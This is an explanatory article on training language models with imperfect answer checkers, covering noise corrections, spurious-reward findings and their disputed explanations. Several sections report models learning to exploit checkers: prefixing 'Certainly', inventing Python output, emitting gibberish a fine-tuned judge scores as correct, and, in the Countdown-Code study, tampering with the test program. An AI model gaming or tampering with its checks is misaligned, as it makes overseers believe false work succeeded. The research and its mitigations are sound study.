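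Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues, also covered in *Checking the Checkers*, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 even though the researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the training questions. Without the reversals, it reached 76%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the factor of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

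When training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, wrong marks can lower the best accuracy it can reach as well as slow its learning. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β) if the marks are perfect, but only by exp(0.7/β) if the factor is 0.7, where β is the penalty weight. For a model that starts at 20% correct, with β at 0.5, the best attainable accuracy drops from 65% to 50%. With β at 0.1, both values exceed 99%.

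### Correcting for known error rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. One, the backward correction, uses the same surrogate reward as Wang and colleagues' method, so it requires both error rates. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation would cancel the backward correction, so the correction has to bypass that step.

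The forward correction requires only the false-negative rate, m. It gives accepted responses a weight of m and rejected ones a weight of m − 1. If m is 0.2 and the false-positive rate, f, is 0.1, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response then gets 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average, and a wrong one gets 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The model therefore moves away from wrong responses at 70% of the normal rate. To estimate m during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected responses to a small language model to be checked again.

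The forward weights are the mark minus a constant baseline of 1 − m, and a baseline doesn't change the average update. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, likewise describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. The correction still helped by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gain may come from groups in which the checker rejects every response. In standard group training, the model learns nothing from these groups, while the constant baseline pushes it away from all their responses. Comparing this baseline with other constant baselines would show whether knowing the error rate matters.

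A more direct approach is to reduce the checker's errors. Huang and colleagues had a language model with 1.5 billion parameters recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, and training took about 26% longer. Experiments in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) suggest that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. The choice of checker mattered less for numerical answers to competition problems.

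### When a model can learn to trigger false positives

The formula 1 − f − m is no longer reassuring when false positives cluster on outputs the model can learn to produce. Training makes those outputs more common, which raises f, so an error rate measured before training soon becomes out of date.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. They added different errors to a perfect checker and trained two models for up to 500 steps, with four responses per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums.

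| Checker during training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
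| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. With the keyword "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of a mostly sound calculation. Soon almost every response scored 1, so the groups no longer contained score differences to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising. With the keyword "python", the models wrote code that they could not run and made up its output, so training reinforced a habit that gave wrong answers.

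Egashira and colleagues then trained models with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended mainly on how common a phrase was at the start and whether responses containing it tended to be right. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, but rare ones usually disappeared before the model could exploit them.

A checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A checker that accepted near misses only on one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet training with it gave worse results. Exploitation also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned a false 1 only half the time, the models did not exploit it, probably because ordinary calculations soon succeeded more than half the time.

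Using the perfect checker on one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step, and the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

These errors were artificial, but models also learn to exploit errors in real checkers. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small checking model to judge answers more accurately. On a fixed test set, it then recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had not accepted, up from 49%. After about 450 training iterations with this checker, however, the model being trained began to produce answers such as a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the checker scored as 1. The model's scores rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply.

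The original checker, without fine-tuning, was less accurate on the fixed set but did not fail this way. Another checker, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average mark throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of checker when rules are not enough. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to influence the verdict.

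A model doesn't always learn to exploit a weak checker. In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, incomplete tests for short Python programs inflated the training scores but did not change accuracy on unseen problems. The share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps.

### A model that learned to satisfy the tests

*Countdown-Code* (2026) documents models that learned to pass tests without doing the task. In its training environment, a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by tampering with the program that checked its solution. A separate check recorded whether the solution was correct.

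Two of the eight models trained with this mark alone learned to interfere. Khalifa and colleagues, who ran the study, also trained six models on example solutions before training them on the mark, and 1.2% of those solutions contained interference. Two of these six, both from the Qwen family, began interfering within 100 steps of training on the mark, and their true performance collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* reports that interference peaked at 80% to 90% of responses.

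The behaviour carried over to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's exploitation rate there rose from 0.03 before any of this training to 0.38 afterwards. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 0.03 after training on the example solutions and rose to 0.17 only after training on the mark.

Keeping only the example solutions that solved the problem, rather than all that passed the check, removed the inherited behaviour. This can't help models that discover the method without examples, so the checking program needs protection too. In a separate evaluation of language-model agents, stricter graders reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering task success.

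### Improvement from random and incorrect marks

Even when the true score rises, the rewards used in training may not be the cause. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| A response earned 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Its answer was correct | 29.1 |
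| It matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a selected incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| It put an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding incorrect answers led to gains because many of these answers were close to the truth, and because a response had to contain a readable answer to match one at all. The gains from coin-flip rewards are much harder to explain. With coin flips, f and m are both 0.5, so 1 − f − m is zero and the plain policy gradient averages to zero.

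Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of group training that limits how far a word's probability can move during several updates on the same responses. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a word with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but never the upper limit of 1.08. For likely words, clipping therefore blocks some decreases in probability but no increases, so these words tend to become even likelier. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

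This favours a model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random marks raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, that increase alone would add about 10 points, or nearly half of the gain.

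Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Giving a 1 to every response that contained "python" improved Qwen2.5-Math models, although the same rule ruined arithmetic in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. A false positive can help or harm a model, depending on what the model already does well.

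### Replies and failed replications

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo 2, usually improved little or got worse with random or incorrect marks. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct marks had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other four kinds of mark changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark problems in the model's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct marks gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the activation of memorised answers to particular layers of the network. Recall probably doesn't fully explain the gains, because Shao and colleagues found that the model could still solve familiar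 problems after they changed the numbers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains in models outside the Qwen family and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them. It proposes that random marks do less damage to stronger models because more of the responses rewarded by accident are correct. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests this idea by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same responses and random marks. The results still differed, so the number of correct responses rewarded by accident can't be the full explanation.

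Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a standard prompt with worked examples, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues' results support this concern, since even irrelevant placeholder text sometimes raised the starting score.

The proposed causes are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. The dispute matters beyond one model because 44 of the 46 training studies in *Checking the Checkers* used a Qwen model.

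### The need for a random-score control

A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't show that the feedback carried information. A study needs a control run with random scores but the same model, prompts, training settings and number of steps. The constant score that Choshen and colleagues used in translation won't work here, because group training subtracts the group's average score and leaves every response with a weight of zero.

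Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct marks raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random marks. If the effect of the answer key simply adds to the effect of training with random marks, crediting the key with all 29.1 points would overstate its contribution nearly fourfold. Random marks can raise or lower accuracy by chance, so the random-mark control needs several runs, preferably with a second model family and a benchmark newer than both models.

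The control can't show whether a model is exploiting its checker, because the checker's marks carry information even then, though partly about the checker's mistakes. Detecting exploitation requires scoring some of the model's current outputs on the true objective.
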